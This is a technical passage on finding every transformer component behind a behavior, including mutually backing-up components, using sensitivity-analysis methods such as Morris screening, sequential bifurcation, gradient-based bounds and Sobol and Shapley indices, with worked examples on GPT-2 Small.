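An auditor should be more cautious than Vaidvanathan and colleagues, who treat small interactions as a sign that single effects can be trusted. Under that test, an auditor would trust the single effect of L11H2. The estimates also need many prompts, because for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

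Only a search over every combination of components is guaranteed to find all interactions, and each added component doubles the number of combinations. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Testing them all at a thousand runs a second would take around 7 × 10³² years. Testing every pair of heads takes only 10,296 runs, or about ten seconds, but it would miss a component with two backups, because removing that component has no effect until both backups are removed too. For Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron components, even testing every pair would take more than 100 million years at the same rate.

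Wang and colleagues made the search manageable by forming a hypothesis about what the name movers do and disabling them as a group. Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest automating that step by grouping components with similar functions, though they caution that other models may not divide into groups as neatly as GPT-2 does on this task. Other researchers have developed methods that search for interactions at scale. An auditor with no hypothesis can also test components one at a time but repeat each test with the other components in many randomly chosen states, so that some runs start with a backup already disabled.

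## Screening many components with few model runs

One-at-a-time tests miss backups because every test starts from the same state. An auditor can instead start each test from a different random state and still change only one component at a time, so that the cause of any change in the score is clear. Max Morris proposed this method for computer simulations in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991). It is now a standard method of screening, which means using few model runs to separate the components that may matter from those an analyst can ignore.

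Screening relies on factor sparsity, the assumption that only a small proportion of the inputs has a substantial effect (Woods and Lewis, 2015, *Design of Experiments for Screening*). If many inputs have substantial effects, a small experiment may miss some of them. Woods and Lewis add that analysts, like auditors, often care more about missing an important input than about flagging an unimportant one.

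### The Morris method

With one on/off gate per component, the method works as follows.

1. Set every gate to 1 or 0 at random and record the behavior score. In a transformer, this means running the clean input and overwriting the output of every component whose gate is 0, while the rest recompute.
2. Flip the gate of one component, chosen at random, and record the new score. The difference between the score with the gate at 1 and the score with it at 0 is the component's elementary effect in that state.
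3. Leave that gate flipped, flip another, and continue until every gate has changed once. This completes one path.
4. Start again from a new random state.

A path through k components takes k + 1 runs, because each run in the middle of the path serves two comparisons. With r paths, the total is r(k + 1). One path through the four-component example might look like this:

| Gates x₁ to x₄ | Change | Score | Elementary effect |
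|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | start | 4.027 | |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | flip 2 | 4.027 | component 2: 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | flip 1 | 5.027 | component 1: 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | flip 3 | 1.027 | component 3: 4 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | flip 4 | 4.973 | component 4: 3.95 |

Component 2 has no effect because component 3 still has its original activation. When the path reaches component 3, its backup is already off, so the full effect of 4 appears. Other paths give other combinations. The auditor then computes the mean absolute effect of each component and the spread (standard deviation) of its effects. Over many paths, these approach the following values:

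| Component | Activation patching | Mean absolute effect | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 each | 2 each | 2 each |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.95 | 0 |

*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) describes the method as sorting inputs into three groups: negligible, linear without interactions, and nonlinear or interacting. Woods and Lewis point out that the spread of an input's effects cannot separate nonlinearity from interaction. On/off gates remove this ambiguity for a single pair of prompts, because each component always makes the same switch and only the states of the other components can change its effect. If the auditor uses a different pair of prompts for each path, the spread also includes variation between prompts.

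The method also finds joint effects that testing from both ends misses. In the earlier example, three components add 4 to the score if at least two are original, and each component showed zero effect in both directions. From a random state, exactly one of the other two is original half the time, and only then does changing the component change the score by 4. Each component's effect therefore has a mean of 2 and a spread of 2.

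Morris originally used the plain mean. Later users replaced it with the mean absolute effect, because a component with positive effects in some states and negative effects in others can have a mean near zero. In the IOI results, replacing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 with the circuit intact and raised it by 1.08 with the circuit replaced. The plain mean is a decrease of 0.18, while the mean absolute effect is 1.26.

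The pair of runs that showed an effect already confirms it. An auditor shouldn't use activation patching for this, because a single patch from the clean state would again show no effect for components 2 and 3. The same runs can also identify the backup. In the example, component 2 has an effect exactly when component 3 is off. Each unrelated head among GPT-2 Small's 144 would have about a one in a thousand chance of matching that pattern over ten paths. Real effects are less clear-cut, but the pattern still gives the auditor a short list of pairs to test.

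### How many paths

Morris used three or four paths, and Woods and Lewis cite later work with 10 to 50. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) varied seven inputs of a physiology simulator along 20 paths, which took 160 runs for each setting.

The number of paths an auditor needs depends on how many backups a component has. With one backup, each path has an even chance of revealing the component's effect, so 10 paths miss it about once in a thousand tries. With three backups, a path reveals the effect only when all three are off, which happens in one state out of eight, so 10 paths miss it 26% of the time and 20 paths miss it 7% of the time. The mean absolute effect also falls, from 2 with one backup to 0.5 with three.

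Woods and Lewis tested several screening methods on two functions with 20 inputs each. One has six active inputs, several of them weak, and the other has ten stronger ones with many interactions. The table compares the Morris method with the design that tests each input from both ends.

| Method | Runs | Weak inputs found | Interacting inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 2 paths | 42 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
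| Morris, 4 paths | 84 | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Morris, 10 paths | 210 | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Both ends, higher threshold | 42 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 10 |
| Both ends, lower threshold | 42 | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 |

Neither method produced a false positive. Testing from both ends looks better here if the analyst picks the lower threshold. But Woods and Lewis explain that neither function contains the kind of cancellation that makes the design fail. When they changed the interactions so that some effects cancelled, the design missed several active inputs.

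Some later versions of the Morris method are designed to limit false alarms. *An Efficient Morris Method-Based Framework for Simulation Factor Screening* presents one that limits the false discovery rate, the share of selected inputs that are inactive. A limit on missed active inputs would be more useful for an audit.

Twenty paths through the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small take 2,900 runs, or about three seconds at a thousand runs a second. At the same rate, twenty paths through Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron components would take about 20 months. The Morris method is therefore practical for heads, whole blocks, or a shortlist of neurons, but not for a first pass over every neuron.

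Random states may also be unrealistic, because half the network typically holds replacement activations. The physiology study partly addresses a similar problem by counting an elementary effect only if both of its runs pass the study's checks. An auditor could likewise discard a pair of runs if the model's output breaks down in either run.

The auditor could also turn off only a tenth of the gates in each starting state, and flip each gate back before flipping the next. This still takes k + 1 runs per starting state, but the mean effect of components 2 and 3 falls from 2 to 0.4, because their backups are rarely off in states this close to normal use.

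### Replacing components in groups

Group screening saves runs by changing many components at once. According to Woods and Lewis, it began with pooled blood samples. A laboratory mixes blood from many people and tests them individually only if the mixture tests positive. An auditor can do the same with 1,024 components by dividing them into 32 groups of 32 and replacing one group at a time. If two groups have an effect, testing their members takes 64 more runs, for a total of 97 including the clean run.

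Splitting groups repeatedly takes even fewer runs. Kramár and colleagues argue that if only one of N components has any effect, finding it by dividing each promising group into b subgroups takes about b × log_b N runs. This is lowest when b is about 2.7, so they tested a version with three subgroups. For Chinchilla's neurons, that comes to about 60 runs instead of 2.7 billion. In practice, the other neurons have small effects that add up or cancel, and attribution patching did better in their tests. They still recommend testing in blocks when the components are too coarse for gradients to be reliable and there is only one pair of prompts.

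If each test starts from the clean state, a group test shows the backup effect only if components 2 and 3 are in the same group, which has a 3% chance with 32 random groups. Even then, testing the two components individually gives zero for both. The auditor would have a group with an effect of 4 whose members seem to do nothing, which at least shows that some of them interact.

Sequential bifurcation handles backups somewhat better. It starts with two runs, one with nothing replaced and one with everything replaced. If the scores differ, the analyst splits the components in half and makes one more run with only the first half replaced. The drop from the clean score to this run's score is the effect of the first half, and the further drop to the fully replaced score is the effect of the second half. The analyst keeps splitting any group whose effect exceeds a threshold, with one new run per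 split. Isolating one important component among 1,024 takes 12 runs.

The second half therefore starts with the first half already replaced, so if the two members of a backup pair fall into different halves, the screening can still detect one of them. In the four-component example, five runs give effects of 1, 0, 4 and 3.95. These add up to the full 8.95, but the screening misses component 2 because its measured effect is 0.

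Woods and Lewis describe a remedy that adds the mirror image of every run, with each gate set the opposite way. The mirror-image runs reverse the order of replacement, so component 2 now comes after component 3:

| Component | Original runs | Mirror-image runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.95 |

The disagreement about components 2 and 3 reveals the interaction. This takes eight runs in total, because the clean and fully replaced runs are mirror images of each other. But if three components back each other up, the auditor would attribute the effect to the last one in the original runs and to the first in the mirror-image runs, and would miss the middle one. To find it, they would have to repeat the procedure with the components in a different order.

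### When group effects cancel

Sequential bifurcation can greatly reduce the number of runs needed when a model suits the method. In *Finding the Important Factors in Large Discrete-Event Simulation*, Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Persson (2003) applied it to a 92-factor model of an Ericsson supply chain. They simulated 21 combinations of factor settings, five times each because the model includes random events, and reduced the list to 11 important factors. This took 105 runs, or 70 hours at 40 minutes per run. Changing one factor at a time, with the same number of repeats, would have taken 465 runs, or 310 hours.

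Screening factors in groups works only if effects within a group do not cancel. Kleijnen and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the direction of each factor's effect and can define its "high" setting as the one that raises the output. In their experience this is usually easy. For example, faster transportation reduces the stock in process and hence the cost. They recommend testing any factor with an unknown direction on its own.

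An auditor seldom knows the directions of the effects in advance. The signs of the attribution patching scores are a reasonable guess, so the auditor could group components with positive and negative scores separately. But a gradient estimate can have the wrong sign, and the direction of a component's effect can depend on which others have already been replaced. If sequential bifurcation replaced the 26 heads of the IOI circuit first, replacing the other 118 would then have an effect of about −1.1, although replacing them from the clean state has an effect of +1.44. A rule that splits only groups with positive effects would drop them. Woods and Lewis are less worried about cancellation in general, and report that the risk can be modest when few factors matter.

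*Validating the Assumptions of Sequential Bifurcation in Factor Screening* (2015) lists a further assumption, called heredity, that an input with no important effect of its own has no important interactions either. Whether backups satisfy it depends on which states the auditor measures them in. Measured from the clean state, component 2 has no effect of its own but a large interaction, so heredity fails. Statisticians usually average an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs. Averaged this way, component 2 has an effect of 2, and heredity holds.

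The heredity assumption can fail even when effects are averaged. Suppose two components add 4 to the score only when exactly one of them is original. Each one's effect is then +4 or −4, depending on the other, and averages zero. The Morris method finds both components, with a mean absolute effect of 4, but a method that assumes heredity would miss them. Woods and Lewis cite evidence, particularly from industrial experiments, that heredity may fail in practice, yet some newer methods still rely on it. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), which chooses each run based on earlier ones, allows two factors to interact only if both have effects of their own.

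### Averaging squared gradients over many states

Gradients cover every component at once, so they can extend the idea behind the Morris method to millions of neurons. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, survey methods that replace elementary effects with gradients at randomly sampled states. Ilya Sobol and Kucherenko proved the main results. The most useful measure is

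νᵢ = average of (∂Y/∂xᵢ)² over all states

where each gate can now take any value from 0 to 1. Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling.

In a transformer, component i outputs a′ᵢ + xᵢ(cᵢ − a′ᵢ), where a′ᵢ is its replacement activation and cᵢ is whatever it computes in that state. The slope is therefore

∂Y/∂xᵢ = (cᵢ − a′ᵢ) · ∇ᵢY

This is the attribution patching formula, applied in a mixed state instead of the clean one. One initial run saves the replacement activations. Each sampled state then takes a forward and a backward pass, equivalent to about three model runs. A hundred states therefore take about 300 runs, whether the network has four components or 2.7 billion.

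Sobol and Kucherenko proved that, if the gates are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1,

total index of component i ≤ νᵢ / (π²V)

where V is the variance of the behavior score over the same states. The total index is the share of V that the component accounts for on its own and through all its interactions.

To prove the bound, we vary only xᵢ and hold the other gates fixed. Subtracting the average score along that line leaves a function with an average of zero. If its slope is small everywhere, this function can't move far from zero. More precisely, its average square is at most 1/π² times the average square of its slope, and half a cosine wave, cos(πx), reaches this limit. Averaging this inequality over the other gates gives the bound.

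In the four-component example, V is 3.28, so π²V is 32.4:

| Component | Slope at the clean state | Average squared slope | Bound on total index | True total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 each | 5.33 each | 0.16 each | 0.14 each |
| 4 | 0.27 | 26.7 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

A slope that is small on average over the whole range of states is a sound reason to set a component aside. A small slope at a single state is not enough. Components 2 and 3 each account for 14% of the variance, even though their slopes are zero at the clean state.

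The guarantee also covers groups of components, because the share of variance a group accounts for is never more than the sum of its members' total indices. If an auditor sets aside 1,000 neurons whose total indices are each at most 0.00001, together they account for at most 1% of the variance.

### Limits of the bound

The bound limits variance over the sampled states, so it can be small even if the score changes a lot in the one state the auditor may care about most. If ten components that all back each other up replaced the pair in the example, their bounds would add up to less than 0.001, because random gates almost never bring all ten close to zero together. Yet switching off all ten would lower the score by 4. An auditor who plans to disable a whole group should also test that exact state.

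The bound can also be too loose to be useful. In one of Kucherenko and Iooss's test functions, the most important input has a true total index of 0.79 but a bound of 3.83, even though a total index can't exceed 1. The bounds for the other inputs are too high by the same factor of nearly five. An input with a true index of 0.0105 still gets a bound of only 0.051, which may be low enough to dismiss it. Kucherenko and Iooss consider the measure mainly useful for finding unimportant inputs, and they warn that in highly nonlinear models it can rank the important ones quite differently from the total index.

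*Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) makes the same point about usefulness, and much of the later theory is about tightening the inequality. One variant multiplies each squared slope by x(1 − x)/2 before averaging, and divides by V alone. In the example, this gives the exact total index for components 1 to 3, but raises component 4's bound from 0.82 to 0.96. Both bounds use the same gradients, so an auditor can compute both and keep the lower one for each component. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) proves similar bounds for a family of such weights.

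The theorem applies to the exact average, but an auditor can only estimate that average from a sample. In a test with four inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss found that the estimated bound could fall below the true total index when they used fewer than 30 samples.

A narrow transition requires many more samples. Component 4's curve climbs over a fairly wide part of its range. If the climb were 100 times steeper, with 1000x₄ − 500 in place of 10x₄ − 5, the slope would reach 0.1 in only about 2% of the range. Thirty random states would all miss that part about half the time, and 100 states would all miss it 12% of the time. When that happened, the auditor would compute a bound close to zero for a component that accounts for about 80% of the variance. With enough samples, the bound would be correct but useless, at about 56.

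The on/off Morris method handles this case because flipping the gate crosses the transition wherever it is. But Kucherenko and Iooss criticize the Morris method because its large steps can't properly account for much narrower effects. For example, a score that rises and then falls back as the gate moves from 0 to 1 would look constant. Missing a transition is a more serious error than missing such a bump for an auditor who plans full replacements. It therefore makes sense to use sampled gradients on all the components and on/off flips on the few thousand most suspicious ones.

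### Random subsets and the AtP* confidence bound

Kramár and colleagues combined random states with a statistical test for missed components. Their estimator starts from the clean input and replaces every component independently with a small probability p, which they set to 0.01 or 0.03. They record how much the score changes and repeat with new random subsets. The estimate for component i is

average effect of the subsets that include i − average effect of the subsets that do not

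Every run contributes to the estimate for every component, but each estimate is noisy because the other replaced components also change the score. If the effects of different subsets have a standard deviation of 1, reducing an estimate's standard error to 0.1 takes about 10,000 runs at p = 0.01. When the auditor has many pairs of prompts, each run can use a different pair, so the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the number of pairs.

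The confidence bound covers the components outside the top of the AtP* ranking, such as those below the first 1,024. It works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold θ, and for each remaining component suppose that its true effect is at least θ.
2. Use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages with different amounts of noise, to see how implausible that is given the component's estimate.
3. Take the least conclusive result among all the remaining components.
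4. Find the lowest θ that the test still rules out for every component at the chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

Suppose the component with the least conclusive result has an estimated effect of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.1. The 99% bound is then about 0.25 + 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.48, so the auditor can say with 99% confidence that no component outside the list has an effect above that. In one of Kramár and colleagues' tests on Pythia-12B, the procedure found the largest missed component fairly early. In another, where no component with a large effect had been missed, the bound kept falling as they added runs.

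The guarantee assumes that effects roughly add up. Kramár and colleagues prove that, if components interact only in pairs, the expected estimate is

effect of i alone + p × (sum of i's interactions with all other components)

Replacing component 2 alone has no effect, but its interaction with component 3 is 4, so its expected estimate is 4p. This is 0.04 at p = 0.01 and 0.12 at p = 0.03, compared with 1 for component 1. With a standard error of 0.1, a typical 99% bound on component 2's effect would be about 0.27, although replacing components 2 and 3 together has an effect of 4. The bound is correct for replacing component 2 alone, but it doesn't cover components that back each other up.

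More runs would not fix this, because they would only shrink the noise around 0.04 and make the auditor more confident that component 2 has almost no effect. At p = 0.01, both members of a given pair are replaced in only one run in 10,000. For a component with two backups, the expected estimate falls to 4p², or 0.0004.

Interactions can also distort the estimates of other components. Even when p is small, the bias can be large if there are enough interactions. For example, if a neuron interacts with 10,000 others, at 0.01 each, its estimate would shift by 1 at p = 0.01. The shift could create a false alarm or hide a real effect of the opposite sign.

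Raising p reveals the backups. At p = ½, the expected estimate for components 2 and 3 is 2 each, the same as their mean in the Morris method. But Kramár and colleagues were looking for the components with the largest single effects, and they found that values of p above 0.03 consistently did worse at this. An auditor who wants to find both kinds of component would need two sets of runs, one with a small p for single effects and one with a large p for backups.

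## Dividing the output variance among components and their interactions

If an auditor sets each gate to 1 or 0 at random with equal probability, the behavior score varies from run to run. Variance-based methods divide this variance among the components and their interactions. Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026), in *Ilya M. Sobol’ (1926–2025)*, trace these methods to Sobol's question of how much of the uncertainty in a model's output comes from each uncertain input.

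### Splitting the score into parts

The division rests on a theorem that goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. If the factors vary independently, any function of them with finite variance splits into a constant, one part for each factor, one for each pair, one for each triple, and so on:

Y = constant + Σ Yᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ Yᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Many different splits would add up to Y. Only one of them also meets the condition that every part averages to zero over each of its own factors. Prieur (2021), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, gives the formulas for computing it:

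- The constant is the average score over all states.
- The part for component i is the average score with gate i fixed, minus the constant.
- The part for a pair is the average score with both gates fixed, minus the constant and the two single parts.

In the four-component example, the average score is 5.5. It rises to 6.5 when gate 2 is at 1 and falls to 4.5 when gate 2 is at 0, so component 2's part is +1 or −1. When gates 2 and 3 are both at 1, the average is also 6.5. Subtracting the constant (5.5) and the two single parts (+1 each) leaves −1 for the pair.

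The condition also makes the parts uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the score:

| Part | Values | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | ±0.5 | 0.25 | 0.035 |
| Component 2 | ±1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Component 3 | ±1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Component 4 | ±1.97 | 3.89 | 0.545 |
| Components 2 and 3 jointly | −1 if the gates match, +1 if they differ | 1 | 0.14 |
| All parts | | 7.14 | 1 |

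Every other part is zero here, but larger groups can contribute to the variance. In the earlier example of three components that add 4 to the score if at least two are original, all the pair parts are zero, and the part for all three together accounts for a quarter of the variance.

### The first-order and total indices

The first-order index of a component is the share of the variance that belongs to its own part. The total index adds the shares of every interaction that includes it. In symbols,

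first-order index of i = Var(average of Y given xᵢ) / V

total index of i = average of Var(Y given all the other gates) / V

where V is the variance of the score. In the example, the first-order indices are 0.035, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.545, and the total indices are 0.035, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.545.

*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate use for each index. If an engineer can pin down only one uncertain input, it should be the one with the highest first-order index, because fixing it is expected to reduce the output variance most. Total indices help with simplifying the model, since inputs whose total indices are near zero can be set to any value with little effect on the output.

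An auditor deciding which components to leave off the list has the second problem and should use the total index, because a component with a first-order index of zero may still matter. In the earlier example of two components that add 4 only when exactly one is original, both first-order indices are zero, although the two components cause all the variation. *A biased introduction to sensitivity analysis* (Gremaud, 2021) proves that a factor with a total index of exactly zero makes no difference over the sampled states.

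The first-order indices in the four-component example sum to 0.86, and the remaining 0.14 of the output variance comes from the interaction between two components. The total indices sum to 1.14 because they count that interaction twice, once for each component in the pair.

Gremaud also stresses that the indices depend on how the analyst varies the inputs. With fractional gates, which seldom bring both backups close to zero at the same time, components 2 and 3 had total indices of only 0.14 each, and component 4 had 0.74. On/off gates are the better choice for an auditor who plans full replacements.

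### How the ranking changes

The table compares the four scores for the example, with ranks in parentheses.

| Component | Gradient | Single patch | Morris mean | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (first) | 1 (second) | 1 (last) | 0.035 (last) |
| 2 and 3 | 0 each (last) | 0 each (last) | 2 each (second) | 0.28 each (second) |
| 4 | 0.27 (second) | 3.95 (first) | 3.95 (first) | 0.545 (first) |

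An auditor with room for three components would make the right choice with either of the last two columns. Their agreement is no accident. For on/off gates with equal chances, the variance indices follow directly from a component's elementary effects:

first-order index = (plain mean of the effects)² / 4V

total index = mean of the squared effects / 4V

Component 2's effects are 0 or 4 equally often, so their mean is 2 and their mean square is 8. Its first-order index uses the square of the mean, 4/28.6 = 0.14, and its total index uses the mean square, 8/28.6 = 0.28. An auditor who has already run the Morris method can therefore calculate both indices without any more runs. Because the total index squares the effects, it gives weak components relatively less weight than the mean effect does. Component 2's mean effect is twice component 1's, but its total index is eight times as large.

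### Estimating the indices from samples

The obvious way to estimate a first-order index is to fix one gate, run the model many times to get an average, and repeat. According to *Saltelli Algorithm*, a short implementation guide, this takes N²k runs for k factors and samples of size N. With N = 1,000 and the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, that is 144 million runs. A scheme that Andrea Saltelli developed from Sobol's original approach needs only N(k + 2), or 146,000, which would take about two and a half minutes at a thousand runs a second:

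1. Draw two tables of random gate settings, A and B, each with N rows and one column per component.
2. For each component i, make a copy of A with column i taken from B. Call it Aᵢ.
3. Run the model on every row of A, of B and of the k mixed tables.
4. Estimate V from the scores, and compute the indices by averaging over rows:

total index of i ≈ average of (Y(A) − Y(Aᵢ))² / 2V

first-order index of i ≈ average of Y(B) × (Y(Aᵢ) − Y(A)) / V

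The formula for the total index comes from Michiel Jansen. Matching rows of A and Aᵢ differ only at gate i, so any difference in their scores comes from that gate. The formula for the first-order index is a version of Saltelli's. Matching rows of B and Aᵢ share only the setting of gate i, so if their scores tend to rise and fall together, gate i must be the reason.

With on/off gates, A and B have the same value at gate i in half the rows, so the runs of Aᵢ for those rows repeat runs of A. The auditor can avoid these repeats by always flipping gate i and dividing by 4V instead of 2V, which is the same as the Morris calculation.

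The required N depends on the purpose. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, tried samples from 128 to 65,536 points on a tiny network with eight inputs, and needed many points even there to separate the confidence intervals. Ranking the inputs takes far fewer. Puy and colleagues tested eight formulas for the total index on thousands of randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs. Jansen's formula ranked the inputs well (a correlation of about 0.9) with only 2 to 20 runs per input, and almost perfectly with 40 to 60. At the higher rate, 144 heads would take 5,800 to 8,600 runs. An older formula by Saltelli and colleagues for the same index had a median correlation of only about 0.35. However, the test functions had no interactions among more than three inputs, so the result is weak evidence about components with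 several backups.

### Errors when most indices are near zero

In a large network, most components probably have indices close to zero, and the two formulas behave very differently there. With N = 1,000, the standard error for component 1 in the example is about 0.001 for the total index and 0.008 for the first-order index, although both have a true value of 0.035. (The 0.008 assumes that the auditor first subtracts the average score from Y(B). Otherwise it is 0.019.)

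The gap widens for weaker components, because Jansen's error shrinks with the square of the effect, while the first-order error shrinks only in proportion to it. If a component had a tenth of component 1's effect, both of its indices would be about 0.00035. Jansen's formula would still be accurate to about 3% of that value, but the standard error of the first-order estimate would be more than twice that value.

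Jansen's formula gives a component that does nothing a total index of exactly zero if the score is deterministic, as a logit difference is. A score based on sampled text is random, and Cho and Joseph (2026) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* that noise in the output makes total indices positive even for inactive inputs. If random sampling causes a tenth of the variance in the score, every inactive component will appear to have a total index of about 0.1.

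### Short lists and groups

If the list of components is short, the auditor can run one pair of prompts through every combination of on/off gates instead of sampling. This gives exact indices for every component, pair and larger group. At a thousand runs a second, 20 gates take under 18 minutes, while 30 would take more than 12 days.

Mazo and Tournier (2024), in *An inference method for global sensitivity analysis*, had to sample because their inputs were continuous. They estimated every interaction among 12 inputs of a cell biology model, using 1,000 samples for each of the 4,096 subsets of inputs, or about 4.1 million simulations. Their method also gives confidence intervals and tests whether an input's total index exceeds its first-order index, which would mean that it interacts with at least one other input.

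An auditor with a longer list of components can treat a group of them as one factor by resampling all the group's gates together. With N = 1,000 and one group for each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, the scheme takes 14,000 runs. In the example, grouping components 2 and 3 gives a total index of 0.42, which counts their interaction once.

### When activations depend on one another

Dividing the output variance among components and their interactions requires the components to vary independently, but activations in a network depend on one another. For example, a head that detects a repeated name and a head that uses that information tend to vary together over ordinary text. Sensitivity indices computed from natural activations can therefore be misleading.

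Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, show that the usual way of dividing variance can fail when inputs are correlated, even for a simple sum. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂, where both activations have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The usual formulas give individual parts of 1.9x₁ and 1.9x₂ and a pair part of −0.9(x₁ + x₂), even though the two activations do not interact. The variances of these parts sum to 10.3, while the variance of the score is 3.8, so they cannot be read as shares of the score's variance.

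Total indices have a different problem when activations are correlated. Cho and Joseph note that if x₁ and x₂ are perfectly correlated, both total indices fall from 0.5 to 0, because each activation explains no further variance once the other is known. An auditor relying on these indices would then omit both causes, much as single patching omits components 2 and 3.

The simplest solution is to randomize the interventions. The factors in an audit are the gates, and they are independent if the auditor sets each one by a separate coin flip, even when the activations are closely related. The variance of the score, as a function of the gates, then divides exactly among the gates and their interactions.

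Random states may still be unrealistic. *Beyond Importance* (2026), which estimates Sobol indices by swapping activations between prompts, bounds the error with two terms. These measure how faithfully a swap carries out the intended change and how far the joint distribution of activations is from independence. The paper treats an estimated total index above 1 as a sign that the swaps have pushed the network outside its normal range. This warning is useful, but Puy and colleagues found that some formulas also produce values above 1 through numerical error alone. An auditor should repeat the estimate with Jansen's formula and a larger sample before concluding that unrealistic states are the cause.

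Discarding unrealistic states makes the gates dependent again. Suppose the model's output breaks down whenever gates 5 and 6 are both at 0, and the auditor discards those runs. In the remaining runs, gate 6 is always at 1 when gate 5 is at 0. Owen and Prieur call such missing combinations holes. Holes make the sampling scheme fail because it cannot change one gate while keeping the other fixed. An auditor who discards many runs should therefore not interpret the indices as shares of variance.

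### Shapley effects

Owen and Prieur recommend Shapley effects for dependent factors. These apply a game-theory rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The analyst reveals the factors one at a time in some order and records how much each adds to the explained variance, which is the variance of the average score given the factors revealed so far. A factor's Shapley effect is its average contribution over all possible orders, divided by V.

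With independent factors, Shapley effects split the variance from each interaction equally among the factors involved. In the example, they are 0.035, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.545, which sum to 1. With dependent factors, they still sum to 1 and are never negative, and they can be defined even when the input distribution has holes. The two perfectly correlated activations get 0.5 each instead of 0.

The weakness of Shapley effects is that they also give credit to inputs that don't affect the output but are correlated with inputs that do. If the score depends only on x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, x₂ still gets a Shapley effect of 0.405. An auditor can usually rule out such a false alarm with one patch. Dilution, where correlated inputs split the credit, is more serious. Cho and Joseph describe a case in which p perfectly correlated inputs each get 1/p. With a hundred such inputs, a real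 cause would get only 0.01, and an auditor could overlook it.

Proportional marginal effects, which Herin and colleagues proposed in 2024, give less credit to inputs that have little influence themselves but are correlated with important ones. They do this by giving unequal weights to the orders in which inputs are added. In one of Cho and Joseph's examples, an input with a coefficient of 0.001 has a correlation of 0.9 with an important input. Its Shapley effect is 0.20, but its proportional marginal effect is 0.0000005.

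Both measures require a lot of computation, since an exact calculation covers every subset of the factors. An auditor who can intervene on the network has little reason to use them to handle dependence, because randomizing the gates removes it. They are more useful to someone who has only recorded activations to work with.

A more ambitious reply is to define a split that works for dependent factors. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that a unique one exists under two conditions: no group of factors may completely determine another, and a measure of the dependence between groups must stay below its extreme value. Natural activations break the first condition if the list of factors includes a later activation along with the embedding and all the earlier component outputs, because the transformer computes that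 activation from them.

### Skewed scores

Variance also weights extreme values heavily. Suppose one switch adds 1 to the score in half of all states, and an independent one adds 30 in one state out of 100. The rare switch accounts for 97% of the variance, although it is off in 99 states out of 100, and in those states the score depends only on the common switch.

Moment-independent measures avoid this by comparing whole distributions instead of variances. One is the Cramér–von Mises index, which *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) studies alongside Sobol's. For each threshold t, it compares the probability that the score is at most t with the same probability when one factor is known. It then averages the squared differences and rescales them. In the two-switch example, the index is 0.94 for the common switch and 0.05 for the rare one,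 almost the reverse of their variance shares.

This index is not clearly better for an audit. It depends only on the order of the scores, so its value would not change if the rare switch added 3,000. An auditor looking for a dangerous behavior that few states trigger wants to find the rare switch, which variance ranks first. If the scores are skewed only because of the scale chosen, as with a probability that is usually close to zero, switching to a logit difference is a simpler fix.

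### Surrogates and given-data estimators

When a model takes a lot of computation to run, analysts often fit a surrogate, a fast approximation to the model, and compute the indices from that. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (Panin, 2019) identifies two sources of error in this approach. The surrogate may not fit the model well, and its indices have sampling error unless they can be calculated exactly.

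Panin's bounds show how strongly the misfit depends on the number of factors. For one common type of surrogate, the bound on the squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−2p/k), where n is the number of runs, k the number of factors and p the smoothness of the model. With p = 2, a million times as many runs would reduce the bound a thousandfold for eight factors, but by only about a third for 144.

Smoothness doesn't apply to on/off gates, but the number of possible interactions is still a problem. A surrogate for 144 heads that includes every pair has 10,441 coefficients to estimate, and it still leaves out interactions among three or more heads. The auditor also can't rely on a good fit, because Gremaud shows on a standard test function that overall fit is a poor guide to the accuracy of the indices.

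Given-data estimators need no surrogate or special sampling design. They sort any collection of random runs into bins by the value of one factor, then compare the scores between and within bins. The same N runs can be used for every factor, so N doesn't have to grow with k. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, found that the usual choice of bins can cause a large bias for continuous factors, even with 100,000 samples. On/off gates need only two bins and don't have this bias. For these gates, the method makes the same comparison as Kramár and colleagues' random subsets with p = ½.

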